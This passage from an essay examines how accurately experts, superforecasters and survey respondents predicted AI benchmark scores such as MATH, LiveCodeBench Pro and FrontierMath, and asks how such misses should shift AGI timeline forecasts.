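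Historical data on how quickly scores rise on new benchmarks could have helped here, but few people seem to have looked it up. A reader pointed out that on an older language test, LAMBADA, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's release. Hypermind's page showed forecasters a chart of the current score, and one participant suspected that it had anchored uninformed forecasters too low.

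Steinhardt then registered his own predictions for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the result on MATH, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the result on MMLU was at the 66th. The Metaculus community's forecasts were slightly more accurate than his, while Hypermind's were again far off on MMLU.

He provisionally ranked the XPT experts above the XPT superforecasters. XPT had asked about 2024, which hadn't arrived yet, so he used Metaculus's newer forecast in place of the outcome. He thought the experts did well because they had made formal predictions with money at stake. In 2022 he had thought experts were even further off than forecasters, but he had based that on hallway conversations.

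A participant in the XPT debate also cited his first results, taking the gap between 12.7% and 50.3% as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". This lesson, drawn from historical data about forecasts themselves, was sound. In the tournament's first stage, superforecasters had given only a 5% chance that the top MATH score would exceed 55% by 2024. They raised their forecasts after Minerva, but the new forecasts were still too low.

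### LEAP's benchmark forecasts

LEAP's panelists made similar forecasts three years later. One question was about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming contest problems that its creators keep updating. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark in June 2025. At that time, the best models solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones without external tools, according to PPC Land's *New benchmark reveals AI coding limitations despite industry claims*.

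LEAP's survey ran from November 20 to December 20, 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, apparently reaching the experts' 2030 forecast five years early.

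That set had only 15 hard problems, so 14% is about two problems and 33% is five. A reader of the Institute's post noted that when panelists answered, the top four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 therefore solved only two more than those four models combined, which the reader thought was a smaller advance than the scores suggested.

The question also favours high answers because a single good result counts permanently. The Institute says that later sets may be harder but that the outcome can't now fall below 33%. A model with a 20% chance of solving each hard problem has a 16% chance of solving at least five out of 15. If developers test it on four such sets, the chance that it does so at least once rises to 51%. A panelist who expected typical scores of around 20% should therefore have forecast a higher record. Some of the miss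 may come from panelists who overlooked this, though 14% still looks too low.

The panelists disagreed widely. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030, so some may not have been surprised, despite the low median.

Murphy and colleagues report that LEAP's experts gave a median forecast of 75% for 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might take a doctoral student days to solve. The public's median was 50%, and 23% of the experts expected at least 90%. These forecasts cover only the benchmark's first three tiers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a best score of 40.7% at the end of 2025, about 34 points below the experts' median for 2030.

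### Forecasters who came close

Not every group has been too low. The same Epoch AI post scores a survey by AI Digest, in which 421 people predicted where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. Their median forecasts for five benchmarks were mostly good:

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 = human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
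| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |

These participants were very different from LEAP's panel. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media. Most had some experience in AI, but usually five years or less, and half expected HLMI by 2030. People who already expect rapid progress are less likely to underestimate it, so their success doesn't show that they understood AI better. They also forecast only about a year ahead, compared with two or three years for XPT's participants.

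Faulty tests may have limited scores on SWE-bench Verified, the one benchmark where the forecasters expected too much. An audit that OpenAI released in February 2026 examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which would limit a model that had not seen the problems in training to a score of roughly 84%. The audit also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which could let them score higher. Epoch AI thought errors in the benchmark were too rare to explain the shortfall, but the audit suggests that the forecasters, who predicted 88%, may have misjudged the benchmark more than they misjudged AI.

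The respondents did worse on measures outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion. The survey had shown them a baseline of $4.7 billion, based partly on old figures, when the correct figure was about $6.4 billion. If they multiplied the baseline by the growth they expected, they assumed revenue would grow 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct baseline. The outdated baseline would then explain roughly half of the miss in proportional terms, and faster growth than they expected (4.75 times) would explain the rest. Epoch AI is less sure that the baseline mattered this much, but many respondents did extrapolate growth rates in their written explanations.

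They also estimated whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 65% for models acting autonomously. All three ratings rose, which gives an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as saying 50% every time. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did. They forecast test scores well but were evidently less skilled at forecasting what would follow.

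### From test scores to dates

The case for adjusting timelines rests on the direction of past errors. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of dangers from AI, argues that AI has surprised experts for over a decade and that organisations therefore plan around forecasts that are consistently too slow. Random errors would fall on both sides about equally often, but a forecaster who keeps erring on the same side can improve by leaning the other way, even before she knows why she was wrong. In another surprise, METR measured a three-hour time horizon months before LEAP's panelists expected one. Some forecasts have been too fast, including those about altered images and SWE-bench Verified, and the events of *AI 2027* have so far unfolded more slowly than the scenario described.

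Bayes' rule can show how much such misses should change a timeline forecast. Suppose a forecaster would give AGI a 20% chance by 2035 if her judgement of AI progress is sound, and 35% if she habitually underestimates it. She thinks there is a 25% chance that she underestimates it, so her overall forecast is about 24%. Two benchmark results then fall in the top tenth of her forecast ranges. Each would do so 10% of the time if her judgement is sound and, say, 40% of the time if she underestimates progress. If the results are independent, the likelihood ratio is 4 × 4 = 16, the chance that she underestimates progress rises to 84%, and her AGI forecast rises to 33%. If the second result adds no information to the first, the ratio is 4, the chance that she underestimates progress rises to 57%, and her AGI forecast rises to 29%.

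She should move either way, but how far depends heavily on the gap between 20% and 35%, which she could not get from any benchmark. That gap depends on how closely test scores track progress towards AGI. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, so many respondents evidently saw a connection. Others accept fast progress on benchmarks and still expect AGI to take decades. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who differs from Lifland largely over how informative benchmarks are. If a high score surprised both of them, Lifland would have reason to move his date much further than Erdil would.

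Forecasters don't always revise their forecasts on closely related questions after a surprising result. The MATH benchmark and the Mathematical Olympiad both test competition mathematics. Yet after the MATH result in 2022, a reader of Steinhardt's post noticed that Metaculus's date for an Olympiad gold medal had barely changed, though perhaps because few people were updating that question. The gold-medal-level result came three years later.

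Another approach is to identify the best short-run forecasters and trust their long-run views. Sarma and colleagues recommend tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with separate accuracy records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. They regard these records as a key input for weighting longer-range forecasts. Such tournaments would help with short-range questions, but results so far give little sign that they would show whose timelines are right. In XPT, the correlations between short-run accuracy and views on long-term risks were all close to zero. The AI Digest survey allows a similar comparison for timelines. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were only slightly less accurate than those who expected it later, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

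A real relationship could still exist but be too weak to detect. If scores on 38 questions have a correlation of only 0.3 with true skill, a true correlation of 0.4 between skill and long-run views would appear in the data as 0.12. With at most 169 participants, chance alone would produce a correlation of at least 0.08, positive or negative, about a third of the time. XPT's result therefore rules out a strong, easily visible link but not a modest one.

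One XPT question will test AGI timelines more directly. It asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. On a logarithmic score, where lower is better, the experts will do much better if he does (2.4 against 4.6), and the superforecasters will do slightly better if he doesn't (0.01 against 0.09). Anyone who puts the chance above about 3.7% should expect the experts to score better on average, although a narrow win for the superforecasters may still be the most likely result.
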